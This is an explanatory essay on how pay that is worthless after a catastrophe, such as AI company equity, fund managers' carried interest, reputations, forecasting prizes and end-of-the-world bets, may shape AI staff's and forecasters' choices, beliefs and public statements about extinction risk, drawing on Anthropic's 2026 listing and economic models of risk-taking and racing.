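# How Pay That Is Worthless After a Catastrophe Affects Judgments of AI Risk

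## What AI developers, investors and safety staff own, and when it pays

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. The funds that invest in those companies pay their managers a cut of the profits, and people who work on AI, including on its safety, build reputations that help them get later jobs. These rewards are worth a great deal if AI goes well but nothing after a catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a collapse so complete that property and careers lose their value. "Pay contingent on survival" means any reward that has value only if no such catastrophe occurs.

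Many people in the AI industry think such a catastrophe is possible. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned investors before its stock market listing that, without responsible development, sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Each of the company's seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. The founders and their staff decide how long to test a new model and when to release it. Does their pay affect these decisions, how dangerous they think AI is, or what they say about the danger in public?

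### The forms of pay

Equity is a share in a company's value. The simplest form is stock. If a company has a billion shares and buyers pay $10 for each, the company is worth $10 billion, and an engineer's 10,000 shares are worth $100,000.

Much staff equity comes as options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company fixes in advance. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported from the company's filings that Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. With the shares selling at $83, the average option was worth about $80. If the shares had sold at $2, the holder could have left the option unused and lost nothing. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share for free once they have met certain conditions (usually staying at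 the company).

Equity normally vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it in steps. Someone whose 4,000 shares vest evenly over four years, and who quits after one, keeps 1,000 and forfeits 3,000. An employee thinking of leaving over a safety disagreement may therefore stand to lose far more in unvested shares than in salary.

Shares in a private company are also hard to sell because there is no open market for them. Staff usually wait for a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors offer to buy shares at a set price. An employee who sells 1,000 shares at $50 each keeps the $50,000 even if the price later falls. After a public listing, people can sell on the exchange, though companies commonly make their staff wait some months. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, NPR reported.

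The managers of an investment fund receive carried interest, a share of the fund's profits that is often 20%. They usually put in only a small part of the fund's money themselves. The venture capital firm Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion stake in Anthropic, according to a *Fortune* headline that ran with *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A 20% share of that gain would be about $1.3 billion, though Sound Ventures' actual terms may differ.

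People who work in AI also have career capital, meaning the skills, reputation and contacts that raise their future pay and influence. Three years on the safety team of a leading AI company might qualify a researcher for a senior post at a rival or in a government agency. Career capital can't be sold. Even a safety researcher at a charity who owns no shares has some, and its value also depends on there being an AI field to work in.

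### What each is worth in three outcomes

In the table below, the share price starts at $83, the price in Anthropic's offering, and triples to $249 if the company succeeds. In the middle column the company goes bankrupt while the rest of the economy carries on. The amounts are illustrative and before tax.

| Holding | Success: the shares triple | Ordinary business failure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
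| 10,000 vested shares | $2.49 million | $0 | Nothing |
| 10,000 vested options at $2.91 | $2.46 million | $0 | Nothing |
| 10,000 unvested stock units | $2.49 million, if the holder stays | $0 | Nothing |
| Cash from 10,000 shares sold at $83 | $830,000 | $830,000 | Nothing |
| 20% carried interest in a $100 million fund that holds only these shares | $40 million | $0 | Nothing |
| Career capital | High | Lower, but other employers still hire | Nothing |

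A baker's savings and a nurse's pension would also become worthless in a catastrophe (last column). AI staff differ from the baker because they gain far more in the first column's outcome and have some influence over which outcome occurs. Selling shares protects them against business failure but not against catastrophe, though they can at least spend the money beforehand.

Smaller disasters don't fit neatly into any of the columns. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic that killed a million people but left courts and markets working, victims would sue, regulators might close the company, and its shares could go to zero. For shareholders, this would look much like a business failure, though it would be far worse for everyone else.

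Wealth on this scale can also give its owner a reason for caution. Someone who is already rich, and whose wealth doesn't depend on the next release, has a lot to protect and little to gain from a gamble. Many people go further and argue that a founder with $20 billion has the best motive to prevent the end of the world, because almost no one has more to lose. But delaying a release can also cost an owner money, and a person without shares doesn't bear that cost. Which motive is stronger depends on how much the delay costs and how far it lowers the risk, and economic theory can state this relationship exactly.

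### How large the stakes are

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a separate private placement raised $26 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reported the day after the listing that an extra allotment of shares had brought the total to $119.5 billion.

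The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Cameron reported that this valued the company at $1.27 trillion, while Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported about $1.76 trillion. The higher figure appears to include shares that don't exist yet, such as those staff will receive when they exercise their options.

On 24 November, Anthropic's share price fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the $83 offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). At that day's low, the shares already issued were worth just under $1 trillion, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures cited in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). On 4 December, after seven straight days of gains, the price reached a record $124.17 before falling to about $114 the same morning, according to a Chinese market bulletin (钛媒体, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

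Anthropic's final prospectus listed 1,774,342,693 shares under outstanding options and 1,026,660,010 under restricted stock units. At $83 each, they come to about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, by the calculation in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That average is before the roughly $5 billion that holders would pay to exercise all the options at $2.91 each, and before tax, which would take much more. It also leaves out any shares that employees already own outright.

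The average also doesn't describe a typical employee, because the earliest hires hold so much. Cameron cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees, about half the staff, hold more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the group above $100 million at 400 or more. These figures come from models of who holds what, and the gap between 400 and 600 suggests how rough they are. By Hill.com's estimates, nearly every employee is now a millionaire on paper, which would include most of the people whose job is to judge whether a model is safe.

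Before the listing, *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) put the founders' combined holding at about $200 billion. Fore notes that they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which still leaves each of them with billions. The pledge changes who benefits from the shares but not when the shares pay, since a charitable donation would also be worthless after a catastrophe. A founder who cares about the causes receiving the money still has a reason to want the share price to rise.

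The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a jointly owned company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). However, a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. It filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had postponed the plan. The filing is confidential, so public figures cover what OpenAI's staff have sold but little of what they still hold. In August 2026 the company completed a tender offer of about $7 billion for shares held by current and former employees, at a price that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, as 李 reported in *IPO前再套现* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Three such sales together come to more than $15 billion. In June, Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*,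 had put the combined amount cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion, so thousands of people may have sold part of their equity before either company listed.

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI also held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

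### Choice, belief, speech and selection

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, gave NPR the example of a company that has a very advanced model and must decide whether the model is safe enough or whether to wait a couple of months for further tests. Suppose that a safety lead with $40 million in shares argues against the delay. Her shares might have had no effect on her position, or they might have influenced it at several points.

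Owning the shares may affect her choice, so that she thinks there is a 5% chance that the model causes a disaster but favours release anyway because a delay would cost her money. Or it may affect her belief, leading her, without noticing, to put the chance at 1% when she would otherwise have said 5%. She would then sincerely think release is reasonable. This second effect is a case of wishful thinking, which means believing something is more likely because one would gain if it were true.

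If the pay affected only what she says publicly, she would believe the risk is 5%, argue for the delay inside the company, lose, and then tell a journalist that the risk is small. Alternatively, she may already have thought the risk was 1% before she applied for the job, and applied partly for that reason. This is selection, meaning differences between groups that come from who joins or stays, and in this case the pay has not changed her judgment.

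Taking away her shares would remove the motive in the first case but do nothing in the last, where the company would have to hire different people. The distinction also affects how much weight to put on assurances. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems' safety, and that it would not bend to business pressure. Someone whose beliefs had shifted could make that promise in good faith and still release a system too early, because how much time they think is necessary depends on how dangerous they think the system is.

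Company documents are weak evidence of what people inside the company believe about AI risk. A company selling shares has a reason to sound reassuring, but its lawyers also want every conceivable risk listed in case shareholders sue. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the first version mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic added text on AI safety in an amended filing a week later.

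Better evidence would have to separate the explanations. A test of choice would compare people who give the same probability of disaster but hold different stakes, to see whether the larger owners accept more risk. A test of belief would need private estimates, with some reward for accuracy, from people whose stakes differ by chance. A gap between what people say anonymously and what they say under their own names would suggest an effect on speech, particularly if the gap closes once they have sold their shares. A test of selection would have to question people before they take the job. If future employees already differ from those who turned down the same offer, and the difference doesn't grow as their shares vest, the pay probably didn't cause it.

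Comparing insiders' views of AI risk with outsiders' doesn't show how owning shares affects those views, because who joins and who leaves can bias the comparison in either direction. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people worried about AI safety, Nolan reports. They could be more worried than the general public and still be less worried than they would have been without the shares. People who grow alarmed may also quit, which makes the remaining staff look calmer as a group even if nobody who stayed has changed their mind. Comparing large owners with small ones inside the company has the same problem, because the early hires are both the richest and the most likely to have arrived worried.

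The recent swings in Anthropic's share price come closer to a test, because they changed the value of what staff owned without changing who the staff were. Their options and stock units were worth about $212 billion at the low on 24 November and about $348 billion at the high on 4 December, a rise of about $26 million per employee in ten days. If a poll had found the staff less worried on the second date than on the first, it would only have hinted at an effect on belief, because share prices move on news about AI, and the same news could give an honest forecaster a good reason to revise an estimate.

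## What theory says about taking the risk

Pay can change people's choices without changing their beliefs. The simplest case to start with is a shareholder in an AI company who knows the exact odds of a catastrophe and must choose between two ways of developing the next model. Real shareholders don't know the odds, and a stake may bias their guesses.

### A slow path and a fast path

On the slow path, the company tests the model for longer. The chance of catastrophe is p0 and, if the world survives, the shareholder's equity is worth u0 to her. On the fast path the chance is p1 and her equity is worth u1. Survival itself, meaning everything in her life apart from the shares, is worth v. After a catastrophe she gets nothing. If she wants the highest payoff on average, she prefers the fast path when

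(1 − p1)(v + u1) > (1 − p0)(v + u0)

Suppose the value she puts on her life, v, is 100. The slow path has a 5% risk, and her equity would be worth 5 on the slow path and 10 on the fast one. The slow path is worth 0.95 × 105 = 99.75 to her. The fast path is worth 110 if she survives, so she prefers it if her chance of surviving is above 99.75 ÷ 110, or 90.7%. She will therefore accept a risk of up to about 9.3%, nearly double the slow path's, for 5 more in equity, which is small next to v.

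Now suppose her equity is worth 10 on both paths. She gets 110 if she survives on either path, so she refuses any added risk. Each percentage point of risk lowers her expected value by 1.1 units, compared with 1 unit if she had no equity, so the equity makes her slightly more careful.

Rearranging the inequality gives the largest added risk she would accept:

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)(u1 − u0) ÷ (v + u1)

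The top of the fraction contains what speed adds to her equity, and the bottom contains everything she would lose in a catastrophe. Equity she already owns and would keep on either path increases only the bottom, so it favours caution, while equity that grows with speed favours risk. The table shows other cases, again with v at 100 and a 5% risk on the slow path.

| Equity on the slow path | Equity on the fast path | Highest acceptable risk on the fast path |
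|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.3% |
| 50 | 55 | 8.1% |
| 50 | 100 | 28.8% |

### The skin-in-the-game argument

Some people think that rich founders have the best motive to prevent a catastrophe, because people take more care when they bear the losses from their own decisions. The third and fourth rows of the table support this skin-in-the-game argument. Both shareholders gain 5 from speed, but the one who already owns 50 accepts less risk.

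But speed usually raises the share price, so someone with ten times as many shares gains ten times as much. Suppose that being first with a new model raises the price by 10%, and that the value of equity to its owner is proportional to its price. Someone with shares worth 10 then gains 1 and accepts about 0.9 percentage points of added risk, while someone with shares worth 100 gains 10 and accepts about 4.5 points, even though she has more to lose.

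The argument is stronger for wealth that doesn't depend on the company's speed, such as cash from shares already sold. It is also stronger for smaller disasters, because the shares would collapse while their owners were still alive to need the money.

### Carried interest as a one-sided bet

When a company fails, its shareholders lose money, but a fund manager may lose very little because carried interest gives him no share of the losses.

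Suppose a fund starts with 100 and the manager takes 20% of any profit. He can choose a sure investment that will grow the fund to 180, or a gamble that is equally likely to leave it at 300 or 0. The sure investment makes a profit of 80 and pays him 16. The gamble pays him 40 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is 20 on average. He earns more on average from the gamble, even though it leaves the fund with an average of 150 instead of 180. After his cut, the investors get 164 from the sure investment and an average of 130 from the gamble.

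His carried interest works like an option to buy a fifth of the fund at its starting value. He gains from every rise above 100, but how far the fund falls below 100 makes no difference to him. This is limited liability, meaning that a person can lose no more than they put in, whatever the harm to others. Putting in his own money would expose him to losses, but he would have to supply about 12% of the fund before the sure investment became better for him.

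Staff options can create the same motive, depending on the price at which the holder may buy. Suppose a share is worth $83 and a decision is equally likely to send it to $150 or to zero. An employee who can buy at $2.91, the average for Anthropic's options, would make about $80 by using the option today and about $74 on average from the gamble, so she should refuse it. A recent hire who can buy at $83 would make nothing today and $33.50 on average from the gamble. Early employees' options have therefore become almost the same as ordinary shares, while new options still gain value from the chance of large swings in the share price.

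If the fund manager gave no thought to his own death, he would take a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction as readily as one with a 50% chance of bankruptcy.

### Wealth and caution

The value of equity to its owner differs from its price. A founder's second $10 billion probably changes his life less than an engineer's first $1 million changes hers.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built this idea into models of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society does best to keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or six times annual consumption, so it makes sense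 to use the AI for a while.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ, which is higher when the value falls faster. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and take a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the AI were twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, society should never start it, whichever value of γ is right.

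In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is 35% if γ is close to 1, but 4.9% if it is 2 and 1.9% if it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because when γ is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit.

Jones concludes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble with their lives for more money. His formula can also be applied to one person's pay. The table below shows the highest one-time risk of death that someone would accept in return for 10% more consumption for life.

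| γ | Person with average consumption | Person with ten times the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.1% |

If γ is 2, wealth makes people very cautious, so the employees willing to take the risk would be the newer ones who aren't rich yet. An employee with average consumption would accept an added 13% chance of death if the fast path made them ten times richer and the slow path made them no richer.

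If γ is 0.5, the pattern reverses and the richer person accepts more risk. Danial Lashkari gives reasons to take this case seriously in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his comments on a later paper by Jones. Studies of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise imply a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Those studies mostly cover people with ordinary incomes who face small risks, so they may not apply to billionaires. Still, we can't tell from theory alone whether being rich makes a founder careful.

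### Selfish people also fear death

A selfish shareholder would die in the catastrophe too, and many people think the prospect of dying deters her far more than the prospect of losing her shares. In the slow-path and fast-path model, v represents how much she values staying alive. Raising v from 100 to 1,000 cuts the added risk she accepts from 4.3 points to about half a point. The added risk she accepts never reaches zero as long as speed pays her something.

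US agencies value a life at about $10 million. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this implies a typical person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. If a delay lowered the value of the safety lead's $40 million in shares by 1%, she would lose $400,000. If she valued her life at $10 million, she would accept up to 4 percentage points of added risk to avoid that loss. Someone that wealthy may well value her life at $100 million, in which case she would accept up to 0.4 points. Fear of death would therefore stop her from supporting an obviously dangerous release, but not one that she thinks adds a few tenths of a point of risk.

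Small risks add up, however. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that a 2% chance of extinction isn't a good enough reason to halt AI development. Häggström points out that if companies accepted that risk with each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases.

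Fear of death can also be a reason to develop advanced AI quickly, because AI might find cures for what would otherwise kill people alive today. When Jones assumed that AI would halve the death rate, the highest acceptable extinction risk rose from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ at 3.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) would raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone were above 97%. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

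These thresholds come from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom includes safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting is often better, usually for less than ten years. He also counts only people alive today, not the future generations that extinction would prevent.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) argues that selfish people should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. Suppose the danger of launching a superintelligence falls by about 10% a year, and a successful launch would remove all other threats to survival. If those threats have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, humanity should launch once the danger has fallen to about 1%. By the same rule, a person who cares only about their own survival and has a 1% chance of dying each year (roughly the rate for a 60-year-old American) should launch once the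 danger has fallen to about 9%.

An older researcher might therefore favour speed even without owning shares. In a study comparing older founders with younger staff, this effect of age could look like an effect of equity. But not every older researcher favours speed. In his blog post *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

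### Harm to other people

The deaths of everyone else don't appear in the shareholder's calculation. She doesn't pay for them, and nobody would be left to sue her.

Even selfish people would want society to spend heavily on AI safety. In Jones's simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of national income a year, even when future generations were given no value. But anyone who pays for safety on their own bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Jones therefore thinks AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no part in the decision.

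Most people care about others, so suppose the shareholder values everyone else's survival at 900, nine times as much as her own. If the choice were hers alone and her equity were still worth 5 or 10, she would accept less than half a percentage point of added risk.

A single employee rarely decides what the company does, though. Suppose her company is about to take a fast path with a 9% risk instead of a slow path with a 5% risk. She can resign in protest, but she would give up shares worth 5 units. The slow path is worth about 36 units more to her than the fast one, but resigning makes sense only if it has at least a 13% chance of changing the company's decision. If she puts the chance at 1%, she stays. Her fear of death and her concern for others count only in proportion to her influence, while she loses the shares however little influence she has. An altruist with accurate beliefs may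 therefore act as a selfish person would. If hundreds of her colleagues reason the same way, they all stay, even though they could have changed the decision by leaving together.

Someone with the power to stop a project can also put private gain first. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of a person who could call off the largest model yet and thinks it has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity. If this person values humanity's future at ten times their own career, the risk is as bad for them as losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project might set their career back by more than that. They have even less reason to stop if they expect someone else to build the same system anyway.

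Pessimism may weaken it further. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that expecting extinction makes people give less weight to the future, much as expecting their own death does, and so gives them less incentive to prevent extinction. For example, if some other disaster had a 50% chance of ending the world, cutting AI risk by one percentage point would do half as much good as it would without that disaster.

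### Races between companies

A founder has more influence over a release than an employee, but he may believe that a rival will go ahead if he doesn't. Häggström lists this as one of four possible reasons why the leaders of AI companies continue despite knowing the danger. They may also believe that humanity is safer if their own company develops advanced AI first, be confident that they can solve the safety problems in time, or be responding to commercial incentives. Only the last reason is about money, so a leader who continues isn't necessarily doing it because of his shares.

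*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. The number e, called enmity, is how much a team minds losing.

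Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. These effects balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

with full safety if the answer is above 1. For two teams, with μ and e both equal to 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, the two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. Information makes this race more dangerous: once each of the two original teams learns its own skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

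Shares in a single company raise e, because they are worth a lot if that company wins and much less if a rival does. Someone with equal holdings in every competitor would have little reason to care who won. Career capital is somewhere in between, since a researcher from the losing team could still get a job with the winner.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), finance researcher David Tan reaches a bleaker result. If a rival is going to launch anyway and the catastrophe would hit everyone equally, waiting gives a company no protection. In the earlier inequality, p0 and p1 are then equal, so the shareholder prefers the fast path whenever u1 is larger than u0, however bad the catastrophe would be. In Tan's model, companies launch even when launching has a negative expected value for them.

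This depends on the rival's behaviour being fixed. Tan describes another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can hold back if they would lose more from the catastrophe than they would gain by being first. Their players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is bad even for the likely winner, and that deterrence and cooperation can influence whether opponents race. And if two companies rushing is more dangerous than one, slowing down still reduces the risk somewhat, and p1 is higher than p0.

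In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates equity that a company keeps from equity that it wins through speed. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If the world survives, each company keeps a fixed stake, and one also wins a commercial prize, with companies that finish early more likely to win. Each company considers only its own stake, even though speeding up endangers all three.

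In Gan's main scenario, the three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, with a 6% risk. If each company chose its own pace but a lottery awarded the prize, they would take 55 months, with a 12% risk.

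The prize makes up half of the total value at stake in this scenario. Reducing that share to a quarter lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, and raising it to three quarters increases the risk to 81%. These results match the lesson of the slow and fast paths, but the numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The rule also leaves out deaths outside the companies, which would be a reason to go slower still, and the benefits that customers would get from better AI sooner.

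If only one company slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would also slow down, but much less, and the risk in the main scenario would fall from 75% to 57%. Changing how one company pays its leaders could therefore remove only part of the danger, even if it made them as cautious as the rule requires.

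## Why forecasts, reputations and bets go unpaid after a catastrophe

A forecaster who owns no shares in an AI company can still have pay that depends on humanity surviving. Suppose a tournament offers a prize for accurately predicting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2050. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to award the prize or spend it. Entrants can win only if extinction doesn't happen, so they have a reason to predict that it won't, whatever they believe.

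### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is p and reports q. If the organisers could score both outcomes, her average score would be

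p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Her report affects only the second term, which is lowest when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, a way of paying forecasters so that they earn the most on average by reporting their true probability.

If nobody can score her after extinction, the first term of the original formula drops out and leaves

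(1 − p)q²

Now she does best by reporting 0%, whether p is 1% or 90%. The table shows her average scores if she believes the chance is 20%.

| Reported chance of extinction | Both outcomes count | Only survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.170 | 0.008 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.200 |

Another proper scoring rule wouldn't help, because all of them give the best score to a forecast of 0% when the event doesn't happen. But people who think the risk is small have little incentive to understate it. Someone who honestly says 1% scores 0.0001 if the world survives, and saying 0% would only lower that to 0.

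The direct effect is on what a forecaster reports, since she can believe the risk is 20% and report zero. But forecasters also learn from their scores, and every nonzero extinction forecast that gets scored will look too high, because scoring requires that extinction didn't happen. Her beliefs could therefore drift down as well. There may also be a selection effect, because a website that promotes its top-ranked forecasters will tend to promote people who gave low numbers, even if all of them were sincere.

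### Reputations

A safety researcher who publicly puts the risk at 20% faces a similar problem. If the world survives, people may remember her for predicting a disaster that never came, while a colleague who said 1% will look right. If it doesn't survive, nobody will be left to credit her or blame her colleague.

Survival shouldn't damage her reputation much, because she thought it was 80% likely and he thought it was 99% likely. An observer who started out trusting them equally should then favour him by only about 55 to 45. Employers and journalists may instead treat survival as proof that she was wrong.

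Reputations also depend on what happens before the final outcome. Suppose she also gave a 50% chance to an AI system killing a thousand people within ten years, and he gave it 5%. If that happened, the evidence would favour her by ten to one, far more than survival favours him. Near misses can also vindicate a warning, just as a crash can vindicate a stock analyst whose clients are still in business.

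Other researchers can also judge the reasoning of someone who warns of a catastrophe before it happens, by checking her arguments and repeating her experiments. The penalty for warning should therefore be largest for people who expect a sudden catastrophe with no smaller disasters first, and whose audience judges them only by whether their predictions come true.

### Bets on the end of the world

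Prediction markets have the same problem. A contract that pays $100 if humanity goes extinct pays nothing if people survive, and if they don't, nobody is left to spend the $100. So its price should be close to zero even if every trader thinks extinction is likely.

Prices for human extinction on play-money sites are above zero, perhaps because traders have little at stake. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a market page from about 2024, listed a 7% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. A version of the extinction market that the site would cancel in 2027 was at 12%. Cancelling it removes the reward for betting on survival, which might explain the higher figure, but different people may have bet in each market.

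The blog Strange Loop Canon describes hypothetical products a bank might sell to someone who wants to bet on disaster, including an "AI Collapse Linked Note" and a catastrophe bond split into layers for misuse, biological attacks and the collapse of society. The first two layers could pay out after a smaller disaster, but the layer for society's collapse might pay in money that nobody accepts.

A bet on extinction can work if the pessimist is paid first. An optimist hands over $100 today, and the pessimist repays $125 on an agreed date if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, this is fair to someone who thinks the chance of extinction by then is 20%, because an 80% chance of repaying $125 costs $100 on average. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% expects to repay $87.50 and should accept. An optimist who thinks it is 1% expects to get back $123.75, so both expect to gain.

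The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, although he might then be unable to collect.

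With no interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he puts the chance of the world ending at 50%. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation on the $100, he would have about $129 by 2030 and would break even at 35%. If he would otherwise have borrowed the money at 5.5% above inflation, he should take the bet at any probability above zero, because the loan would cost him the same $200. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5%.

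The economist Scott Sumner commented that the bet was just a loan, apart from putting two well-known people on record. Yudkowsky warned readers not to take it as a firm statement of his beliefs. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and he wanted Caplan's luck to favor the world's survival.

Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation in 2030. These sums are small, and trust would be a problem with larger ones. A pessimist who spends the money may be unable to repay it, but if he sets it aside as security, he gets no benefit from having been right.

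An AI employee who sells her shares and spends the proceeds makes a similar trade, but her sale is even weaker evidence of what she believes, because she may have sold just to buy a house.

### Extinction risk and interest rates

If a bet paid in advance is a loan, interest rates on ordinary loans might already reflect how likely people think extinction is. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that they do. Someone who expects to die soon has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If enough people expected this, lenders would be scarce and real interest rates would rise.

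In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues describe a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within a year. If he borrows $10 at no interest, he expects to repay only $5 on average, so he should want to borrow at any rate below 100%. He gets the money immediately, so he doesn't need anyone to pay him after the catastrophe.

The general relationship is

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is economic growth. σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending, and ρ measures how much less they value the future than the present, partly because they might die. An extra 1% annual chance of extinction raises ρ, and therefore the interest rate, by about one percentage point.

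Growth raises the interest rate too, because people who expect to be rich later see less need to save now. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Investors who expected AI to bring either extinction or extraordinary wealth should therefore push rates up.

Chow and colleagues put forecasts of AI progress into a fuller version of this model. They assumed about a 45% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2043, and a 15% chance that it would cause extinction if it came. The model produced a 30-year rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without such AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either advanced AI was further off than many people thought, or investors were badly wrong.

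By March 2026 the rate had reached 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He thought heavy borrowing by AI companies was probably one cause.

This argument shows that bond prices could reflect extinction risk, but estimating that risk from them is much harder. A 20% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.7% a year, so it should raise the 30-year interest rate by about 0.7 percentage points. But that rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, a rise that Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' decisions.

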